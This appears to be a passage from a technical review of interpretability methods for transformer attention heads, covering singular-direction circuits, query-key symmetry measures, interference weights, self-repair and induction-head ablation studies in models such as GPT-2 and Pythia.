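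Franco and Crovella also used the slices to trace signals back to earlier heads. For each attention score, they measured how much every earlier head had written along the slices' directions. Many heads seemed to contribute to name movers 9.9 and 10.0 when they used all 64 slices, but inhibition head 8.6 stood out when they used only the selected ones. Of the heads in the trace's most frequent connections, 52% belonged to the known circuit, and these made up 69% of the circuit's heads.

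They tested individual connections by subtracting the traced signal or adding it a second time. Subtracting it reduced the model's margin for the correct name in almost every case, and adding it generally increased the margin. Most of these edits were tiny, and the cosine between the stream vectors before and after the edit was above 0.999.

A newer version of the method produces a separate circuit for each prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) consider every pairing of an earlier component with a singular direction of the later head. They remove the signals with the largest estimated effects until the head no longer attends strongly to the token, then repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals. Most of the resulting signals use only one singular direction.

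In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second, while in Pythia-160M they grouped by the wording of the prompt. Head 9.9 was part of both GPT-2 circuits but received very different signals in each. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the circuit relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The composition score between heads 8.6 and 9.9 is identical in both cases, so it can't be used to detect this difference.

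The descriptions are less certain. A language model wrote them, and in another test, a language model judged whether each one fit the text that activated its signal better than it fit random text. By this standard, which only requires a description to do better than chance, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so parts of each circuit are missing.

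### Whether singular directions are the right units

Singular directions are always perpendicular, even when the signals a head handles are not. Suppose a head responds to two perpendicular inputs, writing (1, 0) for the first and (0.6, 0.8) for the second. The singular components write along (2, 1) and (1, −2), the directions of the sum and the difference of the two outputs. Each component mixes the two signals, so removing either one would change the head's output for both inputs.

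In the same study as the rotation test, Franco and colleagues worked out when singular directions do match the features that a head detects. In their simplest case, a head has to attend whenever feature x is present at the query position and feature y at the key position. They prove that training then gives a rank-one W_QK whose query direction is proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹ x

where Σ_X is the sum of f fᵀ over all features f that can occur at the query position. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, this is the direction of x itself. Otherwise, it tilts away from the other features. For example, if x is (1, 0) and the only other feature is (0.6, 0.8), the query direction is (1, −0.75). This is perpendicular to the other feature, so the head ignores it, but its cosine with x is only 0.8. A singular direction can therefore be the right one for detecting a feature without being the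 feature's own direction.

The average cosine stayed above 0.75 when they made the features in a small trained model about as uneven as they estimate GPT-2's to be. They mostly studied a single head with fewer relevant features than dimensions, and did not compare singular directions with known features in real language models.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested how many singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a task. They gave every direction in the attention and MLP matrices a weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions with as few directions as possible. On the indirect-object task, about 9% of the directions were enough for an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. On a task that requires choosing between "he" and "she", about 3% were enough for 0.75, compared with 0.77 for the full model. Choosing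 directions at random or by the size of their singular values was much worse at preserving the predictions.

A direction's singular value and the words it promotes don't show whether the model uses it. One direction in head 11.7 has a singular value of 22.07, more than twice that of the other pronoun directions that Ahmad and colleagues list, and it promotes words such as "her" and "herself". But its trained weight was almost zero. Its average activation was 0.755 when the correct answer was "he" and 0.774 when it was "she", so it couldn't help the model choose. A direction in head 10.9 had a singular value of only 9.15, but its average activations in the same two cases were −0.273 and 0.652, and its trained weight was 1.

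Ahmad and colleagues also replaced the activations along the pronoun directions with their averages from prompts of the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" answers to "he". Doubling the strength of the directions raised these figures to 100% and 67%. The directions therefore affect the answer, but don't fully control it at their normal strength. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as the model's units. Their training could only strengthen or weaken fixed directions, so it couldn't find better ones.

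Other methods learn the pieces instead of taking them from the singular value decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces that don't have to be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's rank. They train the pieces so that each input needs only a few of them, and removing any combination of the others leaves the output nearly unchanged. In the attention layers of their 67-million-parameter model, the pieces typically spanned several heads. If this holds in larger models, splitting each head separately will divide some mechanisms between heads.

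Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone can't determine the right pieces, because a matrix can be written as a sum in many ways, so they use the model's activations to choose among them. Their method learns features that describe the residual stream and pairs each with one rank-one piece of a weight matrix. A piece is active only when its feature is present, and the active pieces together have to reproduce the matrix's output.

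To score a link between two pieces, they multiply how well their directions match by how much the first piece writes when the second is active:

interaction = average(g_2 e_1) × (u_1 · v_2)

Here e_1 is the amount that the first piece writes along u_1, v_2 is the direction the second piece reads, and g_2 is 1 when the second piece is active and 0 otherwise. If the directions have a cosine of 0.9 but the pieces are never active together, the interaction is zero, even though a score based only on the weights would be high.

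Cao and colleagues applied this to all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, with 6,144 pieces for each. They found a piece for repeated names in duplicate-token head 3.0 and one related to induction in head 5.5. Both were among the strongest contributors to two pieces in the value matrix of inhibition head 8.6. Removing one query piece and one key piece from head 8.6 substantially reduced its attention to the repeated name. Some pieces were less specific than the circuit requires. One in head 5.5 responded to any token that follows a name, although the circuit needs to distinguish the token after "John" from the token after "Mary".

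They also compared their pieces with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method on one matrix from Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and one text that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 57% of the time with the new pieces and 22% with the older ones, compared with 20% for guessing. Their comparisons did not include singular directions, so we can't tell from them whether learned pieces describe a head better than its singular components do. Their indirect-object analysis, like Merullo and colleagues', started from heads whose functions were already known.

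## Symmetry in the query-key matrix: one measure followed from correlation to retraining

Researchers have tested most of the measures covered so far in one or two ways, usually on a circuit they already knew. Li tested measures of symmetry in W_QK in four ways: comparing them with what heads do, removing part of the matrix from trained heads, following the measures through training, and training new models without the structure. The measures did well on some of these tests and badly on others.

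### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

S = ½(W_QK + W_QKᵀ), A = ½(W_QK − W_QKᵀ)

Swapping the query and key vectors leaves S's contribution to the score unchanged but reverses the sign of A's. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) splits into S with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) and A with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A query along the first axis and a key along the second get a score of 2 + 1 = 3. Swapping them gives 2 − 1 = 1.

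Swapping identical query and key vectors changes nothing, so A's contribution must be zero for such pairs. Heads that attend to other copies of the current token therefore rely on S. One-directional rules, such as attending from a verb to its subject but not the reverse, require A.

*Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) similarly describes the symmetric part as controlling how much two tokens attend to each other. This needs qualifying for GPT-style models, where a token can't attend to later ones. Within one text, these models use only one of a pair's two scores, although the same two words may occur in the opposite order elsewhere.

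A symmetric matrix also doesn't always favour similar tokens. The diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 is symmetric, but a head with this W_QK avoids copies of any token that lies along the second axis. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) proves that for all but exceptional weights, S has exactly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, which means 64 of each in GPT-2 small. An earlier study by Migliarini found 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest in one GPT-2 head and suggested that they made the head suppress copies. But we would expect about half to be negative in any head, so the count is not evidence of suppression.

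### Two measures and their baselines

Li's simpler measure is the antisymmetric share, ‖A‖_F / ‖W_QK‖_F. It is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1 for an antisymmetric one. The other is the imaginary share of the eigenvalues:

Σ |Im λ_i| / Σ |λ_i|

Here Im λ is the imaginary part of an eigenvalue, which is non-zero only if the matrix rotates some vectors.

| Rows of W_QK | What it does to a vector | Antisymmetric share | Imaginary share |
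|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), (0, 1) | stretches it along one axis | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3), (1, 0) | swaps its entries and stretches one | 0.45 | 0 |
| (1, −1), (1, 1) | rotates it by 45 degrees and stretches it | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0, −1), (1, 0) | rotates it by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 |

The second matrix is partly antisymmetric because it treats its two axes unequally, but its eigenvalues are real, so the two measures can differ. Both are computed from W_QK, so neither depends on a head's internal coordinates.

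Random matrices have high antisymmetric and imaginary shares. O'Desky proves that for a head with random Gaussian weights, the antisymmetric part A makes up on average a fraction ½ − 1/(2d) of the squared Frobenius norm, where d is the width of the residual stream, regardless of the head dimension. For d = 768 this fraction is 0.499, and its square root, about 0.707, is the baseline for the antisymmetric share. For the imaginary share, Li kept the singular values of GPT-2's heads, randomised their directions, and got a baseline of 0.608.

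A head with structure can score 0.707, the same as random weights. Suppose a head follows the skip-trigram rule of attending from "in" to "keep", and the two words have perpendicular vectors. Its W_QK has rank one, and half of its squared norm is antisymmetric. The rule is purely one-way, but its score is still 0.707, which is the highest a rank-one matrix can get.

O'Desky checked 9,512 trained heads in 14 models and found that between 76% and 99% of the heads in each model were more symmetric than random ones. O'Desky considers such measures useful for classifying heads, but says they don't identify what a head computes.

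### Symmetry across whole models

Part of the symmetry in W_QK comes from what the model was trained to predict. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) shows that each training step changes W_QK by a weighted sum of matrices x_i x_jᵀ, one for each pair of tokens in which j helps to predict i. BERT-style models fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so two tokens can each help to predict the other. If the two weights are similar, the sum of the terms x_i x_jᵀ and x_j x_iᵀ is nearly symmetric. GPT-style models predict each token only from earlier ones, so each pair contributes only one of these terms.

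Their symmetry score is based on the difference between the squared norms of S and A, divided by the squared norm of W_QK. This equals 1 − 2a², where a is the antisymmetric share. The printed formula has an extra factor of two, which conflicts with the stated range of −1 to 1. BERT-style models had clearly higher scores than GPT-style ones across many model families, including image and audio models.

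Saponati and colleagues also trained BERT-style models that started with W_K equal to W_Q, which makes W_QK symmetric. Twelve-layer models reached the usual final loss in 20% fewer epochs on Wikipedia and 35% fewer on another text collection, but no sooner on a third. Starting with a symmetric matrix therefore seems to help these models, at least on some data.

Each of their scores describes a whole layer rather than a single head, because it is computed from the product of the layer's stacked query and key weights, which equals the sum of its heads' W_QK matrices. If one head had the matrix W and another had Wᵀ, the two matrices would sum to a perfectly symmetric one even if both heads were strongly directional.

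In *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, Jamil and Kapadia (2026) split the scores of 1,776 heads from five models into an antisymmetric part, which they call "routing", and a symmetric part, which they call "filtering". On short texts, routing was the larger part in only 48 of the 720 heads in GPT-2 Large. This count may overstate how much matching the heads do, because adding the same amount to every score enlarges the symmetric part without changing attention.

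They then removed each part from every head of GPT-2 Large at once. Perplexity rose from 14 to 985 without the antisymmetric scores and to 12,034 without the symmetric ones. The model relies heavily on both parts, and more on the symmetric one. But removing a part from all heads together can't show which heads need it or for what.

### Correlation with head functions

Li's four tests address that question for individual heads. Each one could establish something different.

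| Test | What a positive result would establish |
|---|---|
| Correlate the measures with head behaviour | The measures describe which heads do what |
| Remove the structure from a trained head | The trained model relies on it |
| Follow the measures through training | They can identify a head before it takes on its function |
| Train new models without the structure, and see them fail | The function requires it |

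In the first test, Li compared the antisymmetric share of the query-key matrix in each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with three behavioural scores. Another measure was the share of the eigenvalues' total magnitude that comes from positive eigenvalues.

| Rank correlation with | Previous-token score | Duplicate-token score | Induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric share | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
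| Positive share of eigenvalues | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 |

Duplicate-token heads are symmetric, as expected of heads that compare a token with copies of itself. Previous-token heads attend in one direction, which fits their higher antisymmetric share. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in ranks, so the measure describes tendencies across heads and can't reliably classify a single one. Depth may also contribute, since most heads that score low on both the antisymmetric and imaginary shares are in the first layer.

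The result for induction heads contradicted Li's preregistered prediction that they would be directional. Li had recorded another possible explanation before computing the correlations. An induction head compares the current token with information that a previous-token head has already moved, so the earlier head would handle the direction and the induction head would only have to match content. This explanation fits the composition scores, in which head 4.11 ranks first for GPT-2's induction heads and head 5.2 of Pythia-410m ranks first for three induction heads in that model.

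The composition scores confirm that the heads are connected, but they don't explain why W_QK should be symmetric. Suppose a previous-token head reads two tokens along e1 and e2 and writes them along new directions e3 and e4. The induction head can then match e1 in the query with e3 in the key, and e2 with e4. The combined matrix W_QK^ind W_OV^prev is symmetric and matches each token with itself, but the induction head's own W_QK has an antisymmetric share of 0.707. It would be symmetric only if the previous-token head wrote each token along the direction in which the induction head's query reads it. Li's correlation suggests that real heads come closer to this than random ones do, but a composition score can be high whether or not W_QK is symmetric.

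### Previous-token heads in seven models

Li repeated the comparison in six more models to test whether the way a model represents position affects the result. Three of the seven models add learned position vectors to the stream. BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi, which subtracts from each score a penalty that grows with distance, so W_QK doesn't need to carry position information. The other three use rotary embeddings (RoPE), applied to a quarter of each head's dimensions in the Pythia models and to all of them in Llama.

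For the five strongest previous-token heads in each model, the last column gives the median percentile of their imaginary shares among all the model's heads.

| Model | Positions | Correlation of antisymmetric share with previous-token score | Median percentile of imaginary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned | +0.47 | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned | +0.08 | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | +0.35 | 14 |
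| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | +0.13 | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE | +0.57 | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE | +0.31 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE | +0.32 | 79 |

The strongest previous-token heads look more rotational than their neighbours in all three RoPE models and in none of the other models. In Pythia-410m, however, these heads are only about as rotational as random matrices.

A small example shows why RoPE could have this effect. Suppose a rotary pair turns by 60 degrees per token, and every token has the same component (1, 0) in the two dimensions that the head reads. If W_Q is the identity and W_K turns its input back by 60 degrees, the score at distance Δ is cos(60° × (Δ − 1)). The previous token scores 1, while the current token and the token two positions back each score 0.5. W_QK is then a rotation by 60 degrees, with an imaginary share of 0.87.

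A symmetric matrix can do the same job with learned position vectors by giving neighbouring positions a high score. The next token gets the same high score as the previous one, but causal attention masks out the next token.

The small number of models limits the statistical evidence. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so a perfect separation has a p-value of 1/35, or 0.029, the lowest possible. The separation was also perfect when Li used the top one, three or ten heads. But the two Pythia models belong to one family. If we count them as one, there are 15 ways to choose two families out of six, and the p-value rises to 0.067. Only one model uses ALiBi, and one applies RoPE to all dimensions.

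The choice of statistic also matters. Across all heads, the imaginary share doesn't separate the position schemes. After Li controlled for the antisymmetric share, the correlation between the imaginary share and previous-token behaviour was −0.21 in GPT-2, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and between +0.20 and +0.50 in the other six models. Li argues that the many heads with almost no previous-token behaviour dominate this correlation and that the strongest heads are more informative. This is reasonable, but the preregistered questions Li lists don't include the comparison of the strongest heads, so that comparison needs repeating on new models.

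### Removing one part from a trained head

In the second test, Li replaced W_QK in one GPT-2 head at a time with either S or A and measured the loss on ordinary text. The increases in loss across all 144 heads summed to 2.60 for removing S and 0.39 for removing A. Removing A from any one head raised the loss by at most 0.02.

On repeated random sequences, removing A from induction head 5.1 raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from 81% to 17%. This increase was 15 times the next largest, which came from previous-token head 4.11. Removing A from induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 raised the loss by only about 0.03.

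The model therefore relies on the antisymmetric part of head 5.1, even though induction heads tend to be symmetric. None of the weight-based measures, including the norm of A itself, predicted in which heads this part would matter. Their correlations with the size of the effect were all about 0.1 or less.

The ablation also doesn't establish that head 5.1 needs A for direction. In the example with e1 to e4, replacing W_QK with S halves the score of every correct match. If the correct token scored 10 and 100 other tokens scored 0, attention to it would drop from 99.5% to 60%. The head would get worse because its scores shrank, and doubling S would restore most of that attention. A control that rescales S would distinguish the two explanations.

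For the RoPE models, Li instead removed the rotary phase, which is the part of a head's score at a given distance that would change sign if the key came after the query instead of before it. The rest of the score would stay the same. Bento's positional ratio is broader, since it measures how much the whole query-key matrix changes with distance, not only the part that distinguishes before from after.

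In the 60-degree example, removing the phase leaves the current token's score at 0.5 but lowers the previous token's score from 1 to 0.25 and the score of the token before that from 0.5 to −0.25, so the head now gives the current token the highest score.

Li removed the phase from each head in turn and measured the loss on repeated sequences. As predicted, the largest effect came from one of the strongest previous-token heads in all three models.

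| Model and head | Rank by previous-token score | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m, 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B, 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

These results show that the trained models rely on the rotary phase of particular heads. Li's abstract says the removal "eliminates" induction, which is too strong. A loss of 1.11 corresponds to a typical probability of 33% for the correct token, while guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

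The prediction also came from the heads' behaviour, not from their weights. The phase's share of a head's rotary weights correlates with previous-token behaviour (+0.42 to +0.53 in the three models), so it could help researchers find candidates without running the model. But removing the phase from other heads with strong previous-token behaviour had almost no effect. These heads may be unimportant for induction, or another head may compensate when one loses its phase. Li changed only one head at a time, which can't distinguish these cases, and did not use path patching to test the connections between heads.

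The phase and the imaginary share are less closely connected. When Li controlled for two summaries of the phase, the imaginary share's remaining correlation with previous-token behaviour shrank by 10% to 98%, depending on the model and the statistical method. In the Pythia models, this correlation still shrank by 31% to 38% on average when Li scrambled which coordinates form rotary pairs. The imaginary share may therefore partly reflect how much a head uses its rotary dimensions, rather than how it uses them.

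### Following the measure through training

A measure that describes trained heads might also predict, early in training, what a head will become. Li followed Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m through 22 checkpoints each, from step 0, when every head was at the random baseline, to step 143,000.

The behavioural score of the head that would become the main previous-token head rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Over the same steps, the phase's share of that head's rotary weights rose from the 3rd or 4th percentile to at least the 90th. Induction behaviour and the composition scores between previous-token and induction heads also rose during this period.

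The measure therefore didn't identify the future head in advance. Ranking heads by this measure at step 512 would have placed the future head near the bottom, although it had already begun to attend to the previous token. Li had preregistered this question and reports a negative answer.

The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the weights or the behaviour changed first between steps 512 and 1,000. This doesn't conflict with the early rise in composition scores that Hoogland and colleagues found, since they used a different measure and a much smaller model.

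Previous-token heads stand out at the end of training mainly because the other heads changed after the circuit had formed. The median imaginary share then fell from 0.61 to 0.395 in one model and to 0.453 in the other, while the previous-token heads kept theirs.

### Retraining without the structure

A trained model can rely on a structure even if it could have learned the task without it. To test this, Li trained two-layer attention-only models with four heads per layer and a residual stream of width 128. Each training sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, and the next token matched the rule 90% of the time. Because the rule changed with every sequence, a model could succeed only by induction, which means looking back at what followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

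Li trained some models without penalties and others with a penalty on any antisymmetric part of W_QK or on any rotary phase, with five models of each kind. The penalties reduced these structures almost to zero.

| Positions | Structure removed | Steps until induction formed | Compared with free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | none | 600 | |
| Learned | antisymmetric part | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
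| RoPE | none | 940 | |
| RoPE | antisymmetric part | about 1,560 | 1.7 times |
| RoPE | rotary phase | about 1,300 | 1.4 times |

Every model eventually learned the task equally well, so neither structure is necessary for induction in this setting. The delays are statistically clear despite the small number of runs. For example, among models with learned positions, every penalised run took longer to learn the task than every unpenalised run.

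The models still formed previous-token heads under the penalties, but in different ways. Under RoPE, the previous-token heads with a symmetric W_QK kept their phase and gave their highest scores to the same distances as heads in models trained without the penalties. A symmetric W_QK allows this because it is the query-key matrix at distance zero, where the phase has no effect. For example, W_QK is symmetric if W_Q and W_K are both the identity. But at a distance where the rotary pair has turned by 90 degrees, a query along the first axis and a key along the second score −1 if the key comes before the query, and would score +1 if it came after. Without the phase, the heads learned a different pattern of scores that still peaked at the previous token.

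Li attributes the delays to models having to give up their position scheme's default solution. The penalty itself may also have caused some of the delay. In a companion note, Li reports that steering models with learned positions towards the symmetric solution, without banning the alternative, slowed training by a factor of only 1.3.

When trained without constraints, the small models with learned positions settled on an antisymmetric solution, whereas the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo are more symmetric. Li had not expected symmetry to be the most harmful constraint for models with learned positions. Longer training might explain the difference, but until someone repeats the experiment at a larger scale, we can't assume that large models default to the same solutions. Li also applied the penalties separately, so a RoPE model that could use neither structure might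 still fail.

In a larger test of the opposite constraint, Jamil and Kapadia trained a 125-million-parameter language model whose scores between different tokens were purely antisymmetric. The only symmetric part was a learned amount subtracted from each token's score with itself. The model's perplexity was 31.1, compared with 27.9 for a standard model with the same training. Removing the symmetric scores from GPT-2 Large after training had made it useless, but this model, trained without them, performed only moderately worse than the standard model. Such a model can still match content if its heads read the query and the key along different directions, as in the example with e1 to e4.

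## When a pattern in the weights is evidence of function

Suppose a researcher finds an unusually high composition score between an earlier head and a later one, and concludes that the two help the model continue repeated text. The conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The score reflects what the heads compute, and not the arbitrary coordinates of their weights.
2. On real text, the earlier head writes a signal along the directions that the later head reads.
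3. The signal survives the layers in between, normalisation and the softmax, and changes what the later head does.
4. The model relies on this connection and has no backup route that does the same job.
5. Continuing repeated text depends on the connection, and not only some other behaviour.

Papers seldom state such assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. A second audit, of 30 papers and with two human coders, found no such section either. Lin and Liu want researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

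### The coordinates of the weights

Researchers can check the first premise without running the model. They randomly change the coordinates inside each head without changing its behaviour, then recompute the score, which should stay the same. Composition scores pass this test, but the norm of W_Q on its own does not.

A measure can fail even if it uses a product of both matrices. Mechanistic Validity's page on singular values gives the size of W_Qᵀ W_K as head dimension by head dimension. But W_Qᵀ W_K is as wide as the residual stream, so the smaller matrix must be W_Q W_Kᵀ. A change of coordinates G turns that matrix into G W_Q W_Kᵀ G⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues but different singular values.

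For example, suppose W_Q W_Kᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The ratio of its larger singular value to its smaller one is 2.6. With G = diag(10, 0.1), the rows become (1, 100) and (0, 1), and the ratio rises to about 10,000, although the head attends exactly as before. The printed size may be a mistake, but anyone who followed it would get effective ranks that are not evidence of the head's function.

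### Interference weights

Two heads can have closely aligned directions even if the earlier head never sends a useful signal along them. *B04 — Weight Alignment* notes that aligned directions may never be active together on the relevant text.

Strong connections in the weights can arise by chance, partly because models represent more features (recognisable properties of the text, such as "this word is French") than the residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of many others. Suppose 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens each have a random direction in a 256-dimensional stream. The average pair would have a cosine of about 0.05 (ignoring the sign), but the largest among the 16.8 million pairs would be about 0.33. A list of the strongest connections would therefore include many that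 arose by chance.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such accidents in a trained model. They define interference weights as connections through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their model, built at Anthropic, had one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features that are easier to interpret. They then multiplied out the matrices to get a separate weight for every connection between tokens, positions, features and output logits, which gave 331 million weights.

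They measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. For a weight w that adds to the logit of token j, it is

½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p_j is the probability the model gives to token j. With s = 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

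Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the experimenter removes the weight. It is negative for a harmful weight.

Turner and colleagues' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When they ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and both are plausible continuations.

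The criteria differed in how well they separated useful weights from interference:

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Size | Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size |
| Effectiveness | The most effective weights in the sample were all helpful, but the middle range was mixed |
| Helpfulness | Measures the effect on the loss directly, but costs too much to compute for every weight |

Weight size was sometimes a good guide. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to Chinese characters and were helpful. Effectiveness was not always reliable, since some of the more effective weights were harmful for a feature that responds to the ends of French words.

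Effectiveness was best at identifying weights that do nothing. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter that kept every helpful weight would leave more than a hundred million. A filter that kept only the most helpful weights might leave far fewer, since Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit.

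A one-layer model has no pairs of heads in different layers, so the study doesn't show how many high composition scores are due to interference. But the same cause applies to these scores, because heads also communicate through a stream with too few dimensions. To check the second premise, researchers have to run the model and record how strongly the earlier head writes along the shared directions when the later head is active. Cao and colleagues' interaction score does this for pairs of learned pieces.

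### What can happen to a signal on its way

A signal that an earlier component writes can still have no effect, for example because another path cancels it. Turner and colleagues studied a feature that responds to line breaks. Its largest positive weights came from position embeddings, which made it look as if the feature depended on a token's position in the text. But position information also reached the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancelled. On average, when one rose by 1, the other fell by 0.993. The remainder was at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

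The useful weights were the negative ones from spaces and similar tokens. Attention provided the information that the text was code of the right kind, and these negative weights stopped the feature from responding to anything but a line break. A researcher who read only the large positive weights would have missed this.

That model had no normalisation layers. In most models, layer normalisation also shrinks a signal when the rest of the stream is large. If the signal goes into a later head's query or key, it then has to get through the softmax. Suppose it adds c to the score of one position, which receives a share A of the attention. By a formula that Turner and colleagues derive, removing the signal changes the head's output by

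((1 − r) / r) × (v̄ − v), with r = 1 − A(1 − e^(−c))

where v is what the head would write if it attended only to that position, and v̄ is what it writes now. With A = 0.5 and c = 1, the factor in front is 0.46. With A = 0.001 it is 0.0006, so the same signal has almost no effect on a position that the head mostly ignores. The change is also zero if v = v̄, which happens when every position that the head attends to supplies the same information.

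A high score can fail to predict an effect. In GPT-2 small, component 8.3.0 had the highest score into name mover 9.9 but hardly affected the indirect-object task. Path patching is the right test for this premise if the experimenter measures the later head's output as well as its attention. Measuring attention alone would miss the case where v = v̄.

### Self-repair and backup heads

When an experimenter removes a component, the rest of the model often compensates, so the output changes less than the component's contribution would suggest. Researchers call this self-repair, and the best-known case is the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

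Heads that opposed the removed component can also make the measured loss smaller. Negative name mover 10.7 suppresses names that earlier layers predict, so if the name movers stop predicting "Mary", it has less to suppress. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the margin, the negative name movers subtract 1, and everything else adds 1, for a total of 3. With the name movers removed, the backups might add 1.5 and the negative heads subtract only 0.2. The margin would then be 2.3, a loss of 0.7, although the name movers had contributed 3.

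Some self-repair happens without any other head changing its output. Before GPT-2 makes its prediction, layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a fixed length. Suppose one head writes 3 along one axis and the rest of the model writes 4 along a perpendicular axis. Rescaling to length one turns these into 0.6 and 0.8. If the head is removed, the remaining 4 is rescaled to 1, so the rest of the model has 25% more influence.

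Researchers can test for self-repair in two ways. They can remove a head while holding all later components at their normal values, which measures what the head contributes when the model runs normally. Or they can remove the head together with its suspected backups, which tests whether the model has any other way to do the job. The name mover heads do the copying in the normal model, but backup heads can take over when they are removed. The backups therefore count against a weight finding if the researcher claimed that the model needs the name movers, but not if the claim was only that the name movers do the copying in the normal model.

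Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* therefore gives the indirect-object circuit only a "method-conditional" pass on necessity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. Components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases or make the model more robust. A model can also rely on a structure without needing it to learn the task, as Li's retrained models showed.

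### Induction heads that matter less than they seem to

A model may rely on a head, but not for the behaviour a researcher is studying. Induction heads are a good test case because researchers often credit them with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether strengthening induction heads during training also makes a model rely on them more.

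They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on ordinary text only and others on ordinary text mixed with short copying exercises. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens, either in the same order, which an induction head can continue, or in reverse. A third group got a random mixture of the two orders. At first an exercise came before about half of the training texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of the same size used the same amount of computation, so the exercises replaced some ordinary text.

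Sabry and Belz then scored every head for induction and removed the top 2% in each layer, with a minimum of one, which meant one head per layer because the layers had only 12 to 24 heads. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on 19 simple in-context tasks, such as capitalising a word after ten worked examples. The figures in brackets are for removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

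| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With same-order copies | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed copies | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With a mixture of both | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

At the two smaller sizes, the copying exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and produced them about two or three layers earlier. The smallest model trained on the mixture had them in five layers instead of three. But the models trained only on ordinary text lost the most accuracy when their induction heads were removed, so stronger signs of induction did not mean greater reliance on it. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had both the higher early peaks in induction scores and the largest loss of accuracy.

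The random controls weaken this result. Removing random heads from the smallest model trained on ordinary text raised its accuracy by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text lost 10.4 points, less than the 14.1 for same-order copies and the 12.5 for the mixture. The evidence for a mismatch then comes mainly from the smallest models.

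Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created several induction heads that can substitute for one another. If so, removing one head per layer would understate how much these models depend on induction overall. But the exercises brought no consistent benefit. Average scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, and at 1 billion parameters the model trained on ordinary text was clearly the best at the in-context tasks.

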